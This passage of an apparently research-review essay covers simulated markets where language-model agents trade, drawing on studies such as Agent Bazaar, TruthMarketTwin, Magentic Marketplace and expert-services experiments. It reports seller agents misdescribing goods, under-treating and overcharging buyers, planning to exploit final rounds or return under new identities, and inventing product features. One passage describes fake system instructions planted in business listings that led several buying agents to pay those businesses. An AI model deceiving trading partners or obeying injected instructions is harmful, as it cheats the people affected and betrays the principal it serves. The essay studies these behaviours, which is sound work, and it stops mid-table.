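*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a used-car market in which twelve sellers and twelve buyers traded for 50 rounds. In most versions, one deceptive agent ran three, six or nine of the seller accounts. All of its cars were in poor condition, but it advertised them as better. Buyers saw up to five listings at a time and could buy one car or pass. Each listing gave a description, a price and, in the main runs, the seller's rating, which was the share of positive votes among the seller's last ten. When an account's rating fell below 0.3, the deceptive agent abandoned it and opened a new one with a rating of 0.8.

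A car in mint condition is worth $50,000 to a buyer in this market, and one in poor condition is worth $5,000. At a price of $45,000, she gains $5,000 if the car is mint and loses $40,000 if it is poor, so she should buy only if she is at least 89% sure that the seller's car is mint.

Karten and colleagues tested buyers running on Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and all three avoided most of the fraud. When there were three deceptive accounts, they took less than 5% of sales revenue. Nine deceptive accounts, three quarters of all sellers, took between 10% and 17%. Buying slowed from about ten bids a round to six.

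The market shrank, as Akerlof's argument would suggest, but it didn't collapse. Some of the decline may just be due to a smaller supply of honest sellers, because nine deceptive accounts leave only three. The experiment also tests only the buyers' half of the argument. Karten and colleagues fixed the number of deceptive accounts, so bad sellers couldn't drive out good ones.

The buyers still weren't careful enough. With six deceptive accounts, the Gemini buyers made heavy losses overall, when they could have broken even by buying nothing. The ratings would have helped them, because honest sellers kept nearly perfect ratings while those of the deceptive accounts fell to between 0.4 and 0.5. The buyers didn't use this difference consistently.

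Buyers did better with a sceptical prompt that warned them that some sellers misdescribe their cars, listed the usual price range for each condition, and told them to weigh the description against the seller's rating and their own past purchases. With six deceptive accounts in the market, the prompt cut deceptive sellers' share of revenue by about 30% and brought the buyers close to breaking even, and they bought about as many cars as before. The prompt combines a warning with market data, so we can't tell which of them helped. Karten and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, on this market, which raised the share of deceptive sellers it detected from 88% to 92%.

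### Buyers who bought everything

In TruthMarketTwin, the online market of Lei and colleagues, GPT-4o also plays the buyers. A high-quality item costs the seller 4, sells for 8 and is worth 12 to the buyer. A low-quality item costs 2, sells for 3 and is worth 4. A seller who passes off a low-quality item as a high-quality one earns 6, and the buyer loses 4.

Ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds, and in one version the buyers' ratings were the only check on the sellers. If buyers expected sellers to act selfishly, they would refuse everything advertised as high quality, and only low-quality goods would sell, as in the two-quality version of Akerlof's argument.

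The buyers bought every item for sale. Lei and colleagues attribute this to the buyers' budgets, which far exceeded the value of the goods. But buyers with large budgets can still decline to buy, and the prompt had warned these buyers that advertisements might be misleading.

The buyers still did well, but only because the sellers were more honest than theory predicts. In an average run, only 46 of the 262 items sold as high quality were fakes, so buyers gained about 2.6 per item. Sellers would have made the most profit by cheating every time, because everything sold regardless of ratings. Their honesty may not be dependable, since in another set of runs fakes made up 26% of all the items listed.

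The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences mentions used-car dealers' guarantees as one way real markets deal with lemons. The deposits in TruthMarketTwin work similarly. Sellers could back a high-quality claim with a deposit of 8, and a buyer who had received a fake could pay 1 to challenge the claim and collect the deposit. An honest seller loses nothing by offering a deposit, so buyers should be suspicious of a high-quality claim without one.

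With deposits available, the number of fakes per run fell from 46 to 14, and the buyers' total gain rose from 776 to 1,485. The buyers still bought everything, so the market improved because of the sellers' choices rather than more careful shopping.

It isn't clear that the buyers enforced the deposits. The total seller profit that Lei and colleagues report adds up to exactly 4 for each genuine high-quality item, 1 for each item sold as low quality and 6 for each fake, with nothing subtracted for lost deposits. The fakes may have carried no deposit and the buyers bought them anyway, or the buyers may have failed to challenge them. The totals may also leave out the deposits.

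### How buyers compare offers

In the expert-services market, the buyer sees all four offers. More often, a buyer has to search for offers. In theory, she keeps searching as long as she expects the next offer to save her more than it costs to obtain. If asking is free, she should ask every seller who might suit her, because a longer list can't hurt her when she can ignore the extra names.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested how agents search. Each buying agent received a customer's request, such as a particular dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It searched a directory, exchanged messages with the restaurants' agents, and paid for one of the offers it received. (A parallel version used building contractors.) The customer valued the order at twice the average price of the dishes, but only if the restaurant met every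 requirement. Her payoff was this value minus the price, so sending messages did not reduce it.

When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Both could evidently ask about prices and amenities and then choose well from a short list.

Longer lists of search results led to worse choices. When the agents ran their own searches, increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced the customers' total payoff by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't lead to better purchases. Bansal and colleagues suspect that conversations with unsuitable businesses clutter the agent's context (the text it works from) and make a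 poor offer more likely to arrive early.

The agents chose the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers the most, took the first 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time when hiring contractors. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents settle for the first acceptable offer. In a companion test with three identical businesses, the order of search results hardly affected the leading models' choices. If the offers in the test of arrival times were also identical, taking the first was sensible. Customers made worse purchases when given longer lists, which is stronger evidence that they search badly.

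Sellers can also claim to be good, but a dishonest seller can do this as easily as an honest one, so in theory buyers should ignore such claims. Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses fake awards, invented reviews or scare stories about their rivals. They gave others descriptions containing fake system instructions that told the agent to choose that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored almost all of these tactics, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. GPT-4o and two small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, often sent every payment to businesses with the fake instructions. Fake awards and reviews also won sellers business from the two small models.

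If buying agents stop at the first acceptable offer, sellers have less reason to compete on price. Bansal and colleagues warn that a business might gain more by replying faster than by improving what it sells.

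## What changes when the same agents trade repeatedly

Without a liability rule, most of the one-round markets failed because buyers refused the sellers' prices and the sellers could not try others. Erlei and Meub also ran the market for 16 rounds with the same four sellers and four buyers, which gave sellers time to cut their prices and buyers time to notice who cheated them.

The experiments on repeated trade omit liability, which had already brought every buyer into the market. They combine the other two rules (none and verifiability) with each of the four objective prompts, both with and without reputation, and simulate 15 markets for each of the 16 combinations. In every round, the prompt includes the agent's own history. A buyer sees earlier prices, her choices and her payoffs. A seller sees his earlier prices, how many buyers he attracted and what he earned.

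Reputation here only means that buyers can recognise sellers. With reputation, each seller keeps the same number throughout, so a buyer can check how Player A1 treated her in round 3. Without it, the sellers have no numbers and appear in a random order. In both cases, the buyer doesn't learn how a seller treated anyone else.

A buyer can still learn a lot from her own payoffs. An honest seller always cures her, so one failed treatment proves that the seller under-treated her. If all four sellers give everybody the small treatment, she needs two visits on average to catch each one, or about eight rounds to catch all four.

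### Why reputation might change nothing

Erlei and Meub predict that selfish agents will ignore reputation, by the same backward induction that kept the cafés at $4. With no rule, buyers expect a seller to cheat in round 16, the last round, however well he has behaved. Being honest in round 15 therefore gains him nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Each round should then look like the one-round market. With no rule, the big price should be 3, and the eight participants should earn 192 in total over 16 rounds, with 128 of that going to the buyers. Under verifiability, prices should be {3,7}, sellers should treat buyers honestly, and the total should rise to 384. Four buyers who always stay out of the market would earn 102 between them.

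*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed how the backward induction argument can fail, and cooperation can last, when players have a small doubt about each other. Suppose the first café sees a small chance that the second plays tit-for-tat, which means charging $5 at first and then copying whatever the first café charged an hour earlier. If the second café is in fact an ordinary profit-seeker, undercutting at $4 reveals this, and both cafés then follow backward induction and charge $4 for the rest of the game. Staying at $5 keeps the first café unsure, and while many hours remain, that is worth more to the second café than one hour's extra profit.

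Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either side defects stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the length of the game. With the cafés' profits and a 10% chance of tit-for-tat, their formula guarantees the $5 price until 123 hours remain, at least in equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both cafés, so it guarantees nothing in a 16-round game. But they note that the formula is very cautious. Even if the first café were sure it faced tit-for-tat, the formula would allow price cuts in the last 15 hours, when only the last hour should have one.

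The doubt can also be indirect. Cooperation can survive even if the second café is an ordinary profit-seeker and the first knows it, as long as the second isn't sure that the first knows. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller found that this model of reputation seemed to predict well how people played in experiments.

Applied to expert services, the argument suggests that a selfish seller might treat buyers honestly at first, so that they think he is honest, and cheat them near the end. The GPT-5.1 buyers could have doubted whether a seller was honest or selfish, because they knew that the other players were AI agents but apparently not what the sellers cared about.

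Reputation can matter even among agents who are all known to be selfish. Backward induction determines what happens in the early rounds only if the last round has a single equilibrium. Here it has several, because a buyer facing four sellers who all charge 3 loses nothing by choosing any of them. She can therefore reward the one who treated her well earlier. Dulleck and colleagues found equilibria of this kind for the market with no rule, in which some sellers charge a big price of 5 for the first nine rounds and buyers are likely enough to get the right treatment. A seller who under-treats a buyer in round 9 saves 4, but he may lose the 1 he would have made on her in each of the last seven rounds. The prediction that reputation changes nothing is therefore the most pessimistic of several for this market.

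### How prices fell and buyers came in

In markets with no rule and the own-payoff prompt, hardly any buyers accepted the opening prices, and sellers quickly cut them. The average big price fell to between 4 and 6. Erlei and Meub report that almost all buyers entered from round 4 onward, but this slightly overstates entry in the markets without reputation. Entry there averaged 67% over the 16 rounds, compared with 78% in markets with reputation. Prices and entry changed in much the same way in markets with no stated objective.

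Prices fell, as they should under competition, but the price of the big treatment never reached 3. Sellers who attracted a buyer charged about 4 for it, while those who attracted none asked for more than 6. Part of that gap comes from the opening rounds, when prices were high and few buyers bought. Still, a seller with any buyers usually had about three and earned roughly 6 a round, while the others earned nothing. An idle seller who cut the price of the big treatment to 3 could have taken all four buyers and earned 4.

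The buyers also entered the market too early. The own-payoff sellers under-treated every buyer who had a big problem, with or without reputation. At a price of 4, a buyer who anticipates this should expect to earn 1, compared with 1.6 for staying out. In the markets with reputation, about half of the treatments failed. Buyers could see the failures from their payoffs, but they kept entering. The standard theory predicts the sellers' cheating, but it also predicts that buyers who face it would stay out at these prices.

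### Reputation with no rule

Reputation had opposite effects under the two prompts. When the prompt had sellers care only about their own payoff, reputation cut the buyers' total income from 160 to 55, below the 102 they would have earned by staying out. When the prompt stated no objective, reputation raised the income of the whole market from 234 to 322, and the buyers received most of the increase. Both differences are statistically significant.

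The first result is hard to explain from the agents' behavior. Under-treatment was universal in both versions, and buyers paid 4.1 on average with reputation and 3.9 without it. Entry rose by 11 percentage points, but a visit left a buyer only about 0.6 worse off on average than staying out. These changes are much too small to cost the buyers 105.

The averages that Erlei and Meub publish suggest another cause, which is that buyers in the condition without reputation may by chance have had more small problems. If sellers give everybody the small treatment, they cure only the buyers with a small problem. The buyers' payoffs, the prices they paid and how often they entered imply that sellers cured 69% of buyers without reputation and 48% with it, although the design makes both problems equally likely.

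The same calculation works for the other conditions. The last column of the table estimates what total income would have been if half of the treated buyers had had small problems and the agents had behaved the same way.

| Rule | Sellers' objective | Reputation | Small problems among treated buyers | Total income reported | Total income with an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Own payoff | No | 69% | 244 | 162 |
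| None | Own payoff | Yes | 48% | 156 | 172 |
| None | None stated | No | 63% | 234 | 172 |
| None | None stated | Yes | 73% | 322 | 203 |
| Verifiability | Own payoff | No | 45% | 158 | 187 |
| Verifiability | Own payoff | Yes | 52% | 201 | 192 |
| Verifiability | None stated | No | 40% | 129 | 191 |
| Verifiability | None stated | Yes | 58% | 242 | 193 |

With an even split, the own-payoff buyers in the first two rows would have earned about 79 and 67, both still below 102, so reputation would have reduced their earnings only a little.

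It isn't clear why the problems were so uneven. Buyers don't know which problem they have when they enter, so their choices can't be the reason. Each condition also includes hundreds of treated buyers, so chance is an unlikely explanation unless many markets shared the same draws. The correction removes most of the contradiction between the two prompts, but it is only approximate, because buyers who had failed more often might have become more careful.

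Reputation still helped moderately, but only when no objective was stated. It reduced under-treatment from nearly 100% of big problems to 87%, and more buyers entered. Even so, with an even split the buyers would have earned about 71, less than if they had stayed out. Overcharging among the buyers who entered rose from 62% to 100%.

Reputation can discipline sellers only if buyers leave those who cheat them, and these buyers mostly stayed. Other experiments suggest that models make poor use of a partner's record. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among model agents, found that reputation was significantly less effective than simple repetition. With reputation, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

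Sellers may also need help connecting a loss with its cause. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write product listings in a simulated marketplace where complaints lowered a seller's rating and a lower rating reduced sales. Telling sellers to be honest had little effect, and under competitive pressure they still invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%. They invented far fewer when a short note after each fall in their rating reminded them to watch their rating and sales and to reconsider what might have hurt them. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not produce the same self-correcting reasoning.

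The GPT-5.1 sellers had neither the loss nor the reminder. According to Erlei and Meub, their record showed how many buyers came but not whether a buyer they had cheated came back.

### Why verifiability helped so little

Under verifiability, reputation seems to have made almost no difference to the markets' total earnings. The predicted total is 384. The own-payoff markets earned 201 with reputation and 158 without it, and the markets with no stated objective earned 242 with it and 129 without it. Erlei and Meub interpret these differences as a benefit of reputation, but all four totals would have been between 187 and 193 if the problems had been split evenly.

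Those corrected totals are close to 192, the amount a market earns over 16 rounds if every buyer enters and every seller gives the small treatment. The agents came close to this, with between 89% and nearly 100% of buyers entering and sellers under-treating at least 97% of the buyers with big problems.

Prices settled at about 3 for the small treatment and somewhere below 6 for the big one. At prices of 3 and 5, for example, the seller earns 1 on the small treatment and loses 1 on the big one, so a buyer should expect the small treatment and a payoff of 2. That is more than the 1.6 from staying out, so entering makes sense at these prices, unlike in the market with no rule.

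A seller that raised its big price to 7 would be making the predicted offer of {3,7}. That offer is worth 5 to a buyer that understands markups, so in theory it would win every buyer. But a buyer that looks only at price levels sees a higher price and goes elsewhere, so the seller has no reason to try it. Competition for such buyers pushes the big price below 6, the cost of the big treatment, and then even an honest seller loses money on each big problem.

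Verifiability stopped overcharging, and it may have helped a little by bringing in more buyers. Erlei and Meub conclude that it often reduced total income compared with no rule, but the uneven problems affect that comparison too. After the correction, total income is slightly higher with verifiability in three of the four comparisons.

The sellers' objective mattered far more than the rule. Markets with fairness or total-payoff sellers earned between 313 and 375 over the 16 rounds, with or without verifiability, because these sellers rarely under-treated anybody, though the total-payoff sellers lost money doing so when there was no rule. Buyers also entered from the first round when fairness sellers opened at {6,8} with reputation and no rule, although no buyer had accepted those average prices in the one-round verifiability market. Even a suspicious buyer can sensibly try a seller at {6,8}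 when there are 15 more rounds to use what they learn from the first visit.

### Whether the sellers looked ahead

The own-payoff sellers cheated from the start, as backward induction predicts, but a seller who never thought beyond the current round would do the same. The prices fit this simpler explanation better. A seller who had reasoned back from round 16 would have posted a big price of 3 in round 1, but these sellers lowered their prices only after buyers had refused to buy.

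Sellers show little sign of starting honest and finishing dishonest, the pattern that the work of Kreps and colleagues suggests. The closest case is the market with reputation but no rule or stated objective, where sellers' intention to under-treat rose by about a third of a percentage point per round, or five points over the game.

Other models do behave that way. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play games of known length, including ten-round games with the same conflict as the cafés' pricing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1, more than half the time through round 9, and never in round 10. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 3% of the time in every round, as backward induction predicts. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when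 it could gain nothing from a good reputation. The larger models in this group played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, with one run per pairing, so their percentages are rough.

Changing the announced length of the game is a better test of whether an agent looks ahead. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) ran this test on models of up to 32 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The largest model cooperated more when each round had a stated chance of being the last than when the game had a known end. None of the models reasoned backward from the last round, so the largest seems to have learned that open-ended games call for cooperation without working out why.

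Agents may also plan to cheat at the end without cheating throughout. In the ten-round market where ratings were the only check on sellers, Lei and colleagues asked their GPT-4o sellers about their intentions before they acted. Every seller planned to exploit the final rounds, and 63% showed an intention to return under a new identity. Yet most of the goods they sold as high quality were in fact high quality.

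## How people behave in the same market

Students departed from the standard prediction in this market long before GPT-5.1 did. Dulleck and colleagues tested 16 versions of the market, which varied in whether they included liability, verifiability, reputation and competition between sellers. In each version with competition, 48 students formed six groups of four sellers and four buyers and traded for 16 rounds, as the GPT-5.1 agents did. The students had to answer a set of control questions correctly before taking part, and they earned an average of 14 euros for an hour and a half.

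The table compares the students with the GPT-5.1 agents that had no stated objective. Those agents are the closest match because nobody told the students what to care about either. These markets had competition but no reputation. The last row is a recalculation, explained below.

| | No rule: people | No rule: GPT-5.1 | Verifiability: people | Verifiability: GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who entered | 73% | 77% | 88% | 99% |
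| Buyers per active seller | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| Average price paid | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Big problems under-treated | 73% | nearly 100% | 53% | 100% |
| Small jobs billed as big ones | 79% | 62% | not possible | not possible |
| Seller's income per round | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Buyer's income per round | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Efficiency as published | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
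| Efficiency measured alike | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.31 |

People and agents entered at similar rates when there was no rule, but the agents bought from fewer sellers. In an average round, 47% of the human sellers had at least one buyer, compared with 26% of the GPT-5.1 sellers. With no rule, only the big price should matter to buyers, but the human buyers chose a seller with the lowest big price 68% of the time. In 19% of cases, they chose a seller who was cheapest on neither price. One possible reason the agents bought from fewer sellers is that copies of one model reading the same four offers agree with each other more often than four students do.

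The agents also paid less than the students. Under verifiability, this is partly because GPT-5.1 sellers gave every buyer the small treatment and could bill only for that, while student sellers sometimes provided the big one. But among sellers who attracted buyers, GPT-5.1 sellers also charged less for the small treatment itself, at 2.7 compared with 4.1 for students.

Fraud was common among the students but varied from person to person. In the version with no rule and one seller per buyer, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, and a similar share always gave the small treatment and charged the big price. GPT-5.1 sellers under-treated almost every big problem when given no objective, but only 2% of big problems when told to care about fairness. A market run on one model and one prompt has a single type of seller instead of the mix that buyers face in a human market.

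Human buyers also reacted more strongly to being cheated than the GPT-5.1 buyers, who mostly kept buying. In the versions with one seller per buyer and no liability, 57% of human buyers entered the market again after a successful treatment, but only 32% did after a failed one.

### Why verifiability seems to help people and hurt agents

According to the published figures, verifiability raises efficiency from 0.13 to 0.34 for people and lowers it from 0.47 to 0.09 for agents with no objective. Erlei and Meub conclude that a rule that works for people may not work for agents. But most of this reversal comes from how they measured efficiency and which problems the buyers happened to have.

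With no rule, people and GPT-5.1 agents had almost the same total income per round, 14.3 and 14.6 out of a possible 24, but efficiency was 0.13 for people and 0.47 for agents. Both studies define efficiency as the income a market earns above what its members would get without trading, divided by the most it could earn above that amount. The students would have earned 12.8 without trading, because idle sellers also received 1.6, so they gained 1.5 out of a possible 11.2. The agents would have earned 6.4, because idle sellers got nothing, so they gained 8.2 out of a possible 17.6.

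The agents' incomes also imply that big problems were more common under verifiability, affecting about 60% of treated buyers compared with 37% when there was no rule. That difference alone would make verifiability look harmful.

The last row of the table corrects for both differences by counting idle human sellers as earning nothing and assuming that half of the agents' treated buyers had big problems. With these corrections, verifiability helps both groups, though it helps people more. People do better than agents with or without the rule, whereas the published figures show agents doing much better without it. In the markets with reputation, the same correction gives 0.40 and 0.63 for people, and 0.36 and 0.32 for agents, so a small reversal remains. The calculation assumes that nobody would have behaved differently under the other group's conditions, which is doubtful for the student sellers,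 who had a reason to sit out a round at low prices.

Verifiability doesn't reliably raise efficiency, even among people. When each buyer faced only one seller, efficiency was 0.18 with no rule and 0.16 with verifiability, and Dulleck and colleagues concluded that verifiability had at best a minor effect. Liability raised efficiency to 0.84 in the same setting.

They explain this by differences in sellers' preferences. With no rule, theory predicts the worst possible treatment, so sellers who care about buyers can only improve on it. Under verifiability, theory predicts perfect treatment at equal markups, and any departure by sellers with unusual preferences makes treatment worse. At {4,8}, for example, a seller who dislikes earning less than the buyer can over-treat a small problem, which lowers the buyer's payoff from 6 to 2, the same as the seller's, without reducing his own. Sellers in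 the one-seller version rarely posted equal markups, and when they did, they over-treated 40% of the small problems.

Liability leaves little room for either effect, because a seller can't under-treat and gains nothing by doing unnecessary work when he could bill for it without doing it. Buyers may also find liability more reassuring because it rules out failed treatment, the only kind of fraud they can see and the only kind that costs them more than they had hoped to gain.

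### Human buyers and model sellers

These comparisons put people and models in separate markets. Erlei's experiments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet also included mixed markets. He ran one-round markets with only Claude agents, with only people, with human buyers and Claude sellers, and with human sellers who could let Claude decide for them.

In the 320 markets with only Claude agents and no liability, no buyer entered, whatever the sellers' objective, so each market earned just the 6.4 that buyers get by staying out. Most of the sellers' offers were bad for a suspicious buyer. But under verifiability, sellers whose objective was total payoff posted {4,8} and intended to treat buyers honestly. Buyers who trusted these equal markups would have expected to earn 4, yet none entered. GPT-5.1 buyers had also refused equal markups, at {5,9}. The two models differed at {4,7}, where all the GPT-5.1 buyers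 entered and all the Claude buyers stayed out, as theory recommends. With liability, every Claude buyer entered and the markets earned the full 24.

For the human markets, Erlei recruited about 300 sellers and 300 buyers in the United States through an online platform. Each person played one round under each rule, with new partners each time, and received a bonus based on their average result, so a loss in any round reduced the bonus. The comprehension questions excluded around 60% of those who tried.

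The human sellers were more honest than Claude was when given the own-payoff prompt or no objective. Between 15% and 20% chose to overcharge, and about 30% planned to cheat at least one of the four buyers. Their prices were also better, at least under verifiability. The three most common price pairs, {2,6}, {4,8} and {3,7}, all had equal markups and made up about 45% of all offers. But these pairs were just as common with no rule or with liability, where equal markups give a buyer no assurance. So the sellers may have added the same amount to both costs without working out what a buyer would infer.

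Erlei then let about 600 human buyers choose among Claude sellers instructed to maximise the payoff of a human they represented. The buyers knew the sellers were language models. The table compares the results with those from the human sellers. The Claude results are for the version that had seen no examples of earlier markets. Incomes are totals for four sellers or four buyers, and efficiency here is total income divided by the maximum, with nothing subtracted.

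| | No rule: human sellers | No rule: Claude | Verifiability: human sellers | Verifiability: Claude | Liability: human sellers | Liability: Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who entered | 66% | 44% | 67% | about half | 78% | 78% |
| Sellers' income | 3.2 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 12.4 |
| Buyers' income | 7.4 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 10.1 | 7.6 |
| Efficiency | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

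Buyers trusted Claude less than human sellers only when they had to rely on the seller's honesty. With liability, they entered the market just as often with Claude as with human sellers. With no rule, they entered less often with Claude, even though its prices of {3,5} were lower than those of most human sellers. Their caution was justified, because Claude gave every buyer the small treatment and charged 5 for it, so a buyer who entered could expect to earn nothing.

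Under verifiability, 66% of buyers entered when Claude had seen records of human trade and posted prices of {4,8}, about the same share as with human sellers. The equal markups evidently reassured buyers, but Claude still under-treated, so they would have done better to stay out.

Claude's sellers earned more than the human sellers despite attracting fewer buyers. The proportional difference was largest in markets with no rule where Claude had seen examples and charged 7 for a treatment that cost 2. Each group of sellers in those markets earned between 9 and 10, while buyers lost money overall. The size of Claude's advantage is uncertain because the incomes reported for the human markets add up to about a quarter less than their efficiency scores imply. This may be because some groups were incomplete, in which case full groups of human sellers would have earned about 4.4 with no rule, 4.2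 under verifiability and 6.8 under liability. The untrained version of Claude would still be well ahead under liability but not under verifiability.

People's trust in models varies by situation. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveys economic experiments and finds that people sometimes avoid AI that would help them and sometimes rely too much on AI that works badly. *Human Trust of AI Agents* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a study of a game in which players choose at the same time. Players who made the equilibrium choice against a language model said they did so because of its reasoning ability and, to the researchers' surprise, its willingness to cooperate. A buyer of expert services benefits less from a seller's reasoning ability, because the seller may use it against her.

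### Letting sellers choose and disclose an objective

Sellers had a reason to use Claude because it earned them more. Erlei let human sellers delegate their pricing, treatment and billing to Claude, and a large majority did. In one condition, Claude always maximised the seller's own payoff. In the other, sellers could choose Claude's objective from the four used in the model-only markets, which raised delegation by six to nine percentage points.

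A small majority of the sellers who delegated chose an objective that took the buyer into account. The own-payoff and total-payoff objectives were the most popular, and about 20% chose fairness. Sellers didn't consider the buyer in order to attract customers, because Erlei hadn't told them that buyers might see the objective.

He then recruited 610 new buyers. All could see which sellers had delegated to Claude, but only half learned what objective it had been given. The table shows the results for the market with no rule, with income given per person.

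| | Own payoff, hidden | Own payoff, disclosed | Seller's choice, hidden | Seller's choice, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who entered | 70% | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Seller's income | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Buyer's income | 1.2 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Efficiency | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Giving sellers a choice of objective did not improve efficiency when the objective was hidden, because prices alone made the own-payoff seller look like the better deal. It charged {3,5}, while the total-payoff seller charged {4,8}. But the own-payoff seller's offer was worth 0 to the buyer, and the total-payoff seller's was worth 4 with honest treatment and billing. When the objectives were hidden, 53% of buyers chose an own-payoff model and 20% chose a total-payoff one. With disclosure, the shares were 11% and 58%.

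Disclosure therefore solved the buyers' problem that a low price could come from either a generous seller or one planning to cheat. It had a similar effect under verifiability, where efficiency rose from 0.52 to 0.72. Buyers have less need to know what the seller cares about under liability, because they are guaranteed a cure. Disclosure still brought in more buyers there when sellers could choose the objective, but the differences in efficiency weren't statistically significant.

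*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which people were less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew that AI was making a partner's decisions, but behaved normally when they were unsure. In Erlei's market, the objective mattered more than whether a human or a model was deciding. With no rule in place and all the delegated sellers selfish, revealing their selfishness raised the share of buyers who chose a human seller from 20% to 53%. When sellers could choose the objective, disclosing it drew buyers away from human sellers, whose intentions were still unknown.

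Sellers may not disclose their objectives voluntarily. With no rule, they earned most when every model was selfish and buyers weren't told. Under verifiability, they earned most when they chose the objective and Erlei disclosed it, at 1.5 each compared with 0.9 when the models were selfish and buyers weren't told. In both cases, a selfish seller would gain by claiming to care about buyers. Erlei could guarantee that the disclosed prompt was the real one, but in an ordinary market somebody would have to check it. Even the real prompt doesn't guarantee honest treatment. When told to care only about fairness, Claude under-treated about half of the big problems in one of the model-only markets.

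### When departing from theory pays

With no rule, selfish and fully rational traders should earn 12 of the possible 24, an efficiency of 0.50 on Erlei's measure. People reached 0.61, because most sellers were honest and most buyers took the risk of trusting them. The Claude buyers in the model-only market correctly refused offers on which a selfish seller would have cheated them, but their markets scored only 0.27 because the sellers set prices too high for a rational buyer to accept.

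The gain from honesty goes to the market as a whole, though, rather than to the honest seller. At {4,8} with no rule, an honest seller earns 2 from each buyer, while one who gives the small treatment but charges for the big one earns 6. Like the cafés, sellers can do well together by being honest, but each could earn more by cheating. Claude with an own-payoff prompt cheated buyers who were used to a fair amount of honesty, and it kept the gains while the total shrank. If enough sellers did the same, buyers would presumably learn not to trust them and stay away.

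Human buyers also don't always gain by trusting sellers. Among the students who competed without reputation, those who entered the market with no rule earned about 1.1 a round on average, less than the 1.6 for staying out. Those who entered under verifiability earned about 2.3. At the average prices there, a buyer who expected sellers to act selfishly would have stayed out too. Buyers gained by entering because sellers treated nearly half of the big problems correctly, even though the prices rewarded cheating.

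When sellers are liable, buyers do better by following the standard model than by being cautious, as some people are. About a fifth of Erlei's human buyers stayed out of the market even though the seller had to cure them and the most common price pair, {4,8}, would have left them with at least 2. All the Claude and GPT-5.1 buyers entered. Agents that follow the payoffs can do better than people when a rule removes the need for trust, but without such a rule they lack the trust that human markets partly depend on.

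It is uncertain how honest people are in this market. The students under-treated 73% of big problems when they competed with no rule, while only about 30% of the online sellers planned to cheat anybody. The students had 16 rounds to learn that cheating was profitable, and their figure counts only buyers who came, many of them attracted by prices so low that sellers would earn little from treating them honestly. The online sellers decided once, before they knew whether they would have any customers. Whether GPT-5.1 looks unusually dishonest therefore depends partly on which group it is compared with.

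## Why some agents sell at a loss

In the one-round market for expert services, the only GPT-5.1 sellers that attracted buyers under every rule were those with the total-payoff prompt, and they priced at or below cost. In theory, a seller who wants money never sells at a loss, because he can earn zero by selling nothing. Yet agents without that prompt have also sold at a loss, in a simulated price war and in a real office shop.

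### When a loss costs the seller nothing

Erlei and Meub instructed these sellers "to maximize the total payoff of yourself and Player B". A seller with that goal can accept any price, as long as the buyer enters and gets the right treatment. Honest treatment creates a payoff of 6 on average, and a buyer who stays out gets 1.6, so each buyer who enters adds 4.4 to the total. For this seller, a price cut is worthwhile if it makes the buyer even slightly more likely to enter, however much the seller loses.

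At the average prices under verifiability, {2,3}, an honest seller loses 3 on each big treatment, or 1.5 per buyer on average. The buyer gains 7.5, so together they gain 6. The predicted prices, {3,7}, would give the same total and leave the seller a profit of 1. Sellers therefore didn't need to take a loss if buyers would have entered at {3,7}. Buyers had good reason to enter, because even one who expected the small treatment every time would have got 2, more than the 1.6 from staying out.

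The sellers had only one round, though, and couldn't be sure how buyers would react. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the opposite risk with the same objective, and its prices of {4,8} attracted no buyers unless sellers were liable. Those empty markets earned 6.4 in total, while GPT-5.1's earned close to 24, so GPT-5.1 did much better by the standard in the prompt. The comparison shows that the objective allows a loss but doesn't require one. Erlei and Meub think that GPT-5.1 prioritized getting buyers into the market.

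With no rule and under liability, the average prices rounded to {2,6}, the same as the seller's costs, so the true averages could be up to half a unit above or below cost. But Erlei and Meub report that the total-payoff sellers consistently lost money in the one-round markets.

Over 16 rounds, the sellers could see that buyers kept coming, and they could have raised their prices. The table shows how the total-payoff sellers did. It includes prices only from sellers who had at least one buyer, and incomes are per person per round.

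| | No rule, no reputation | No rule, reputation | Verifiability, no reputation | Verifiability, reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
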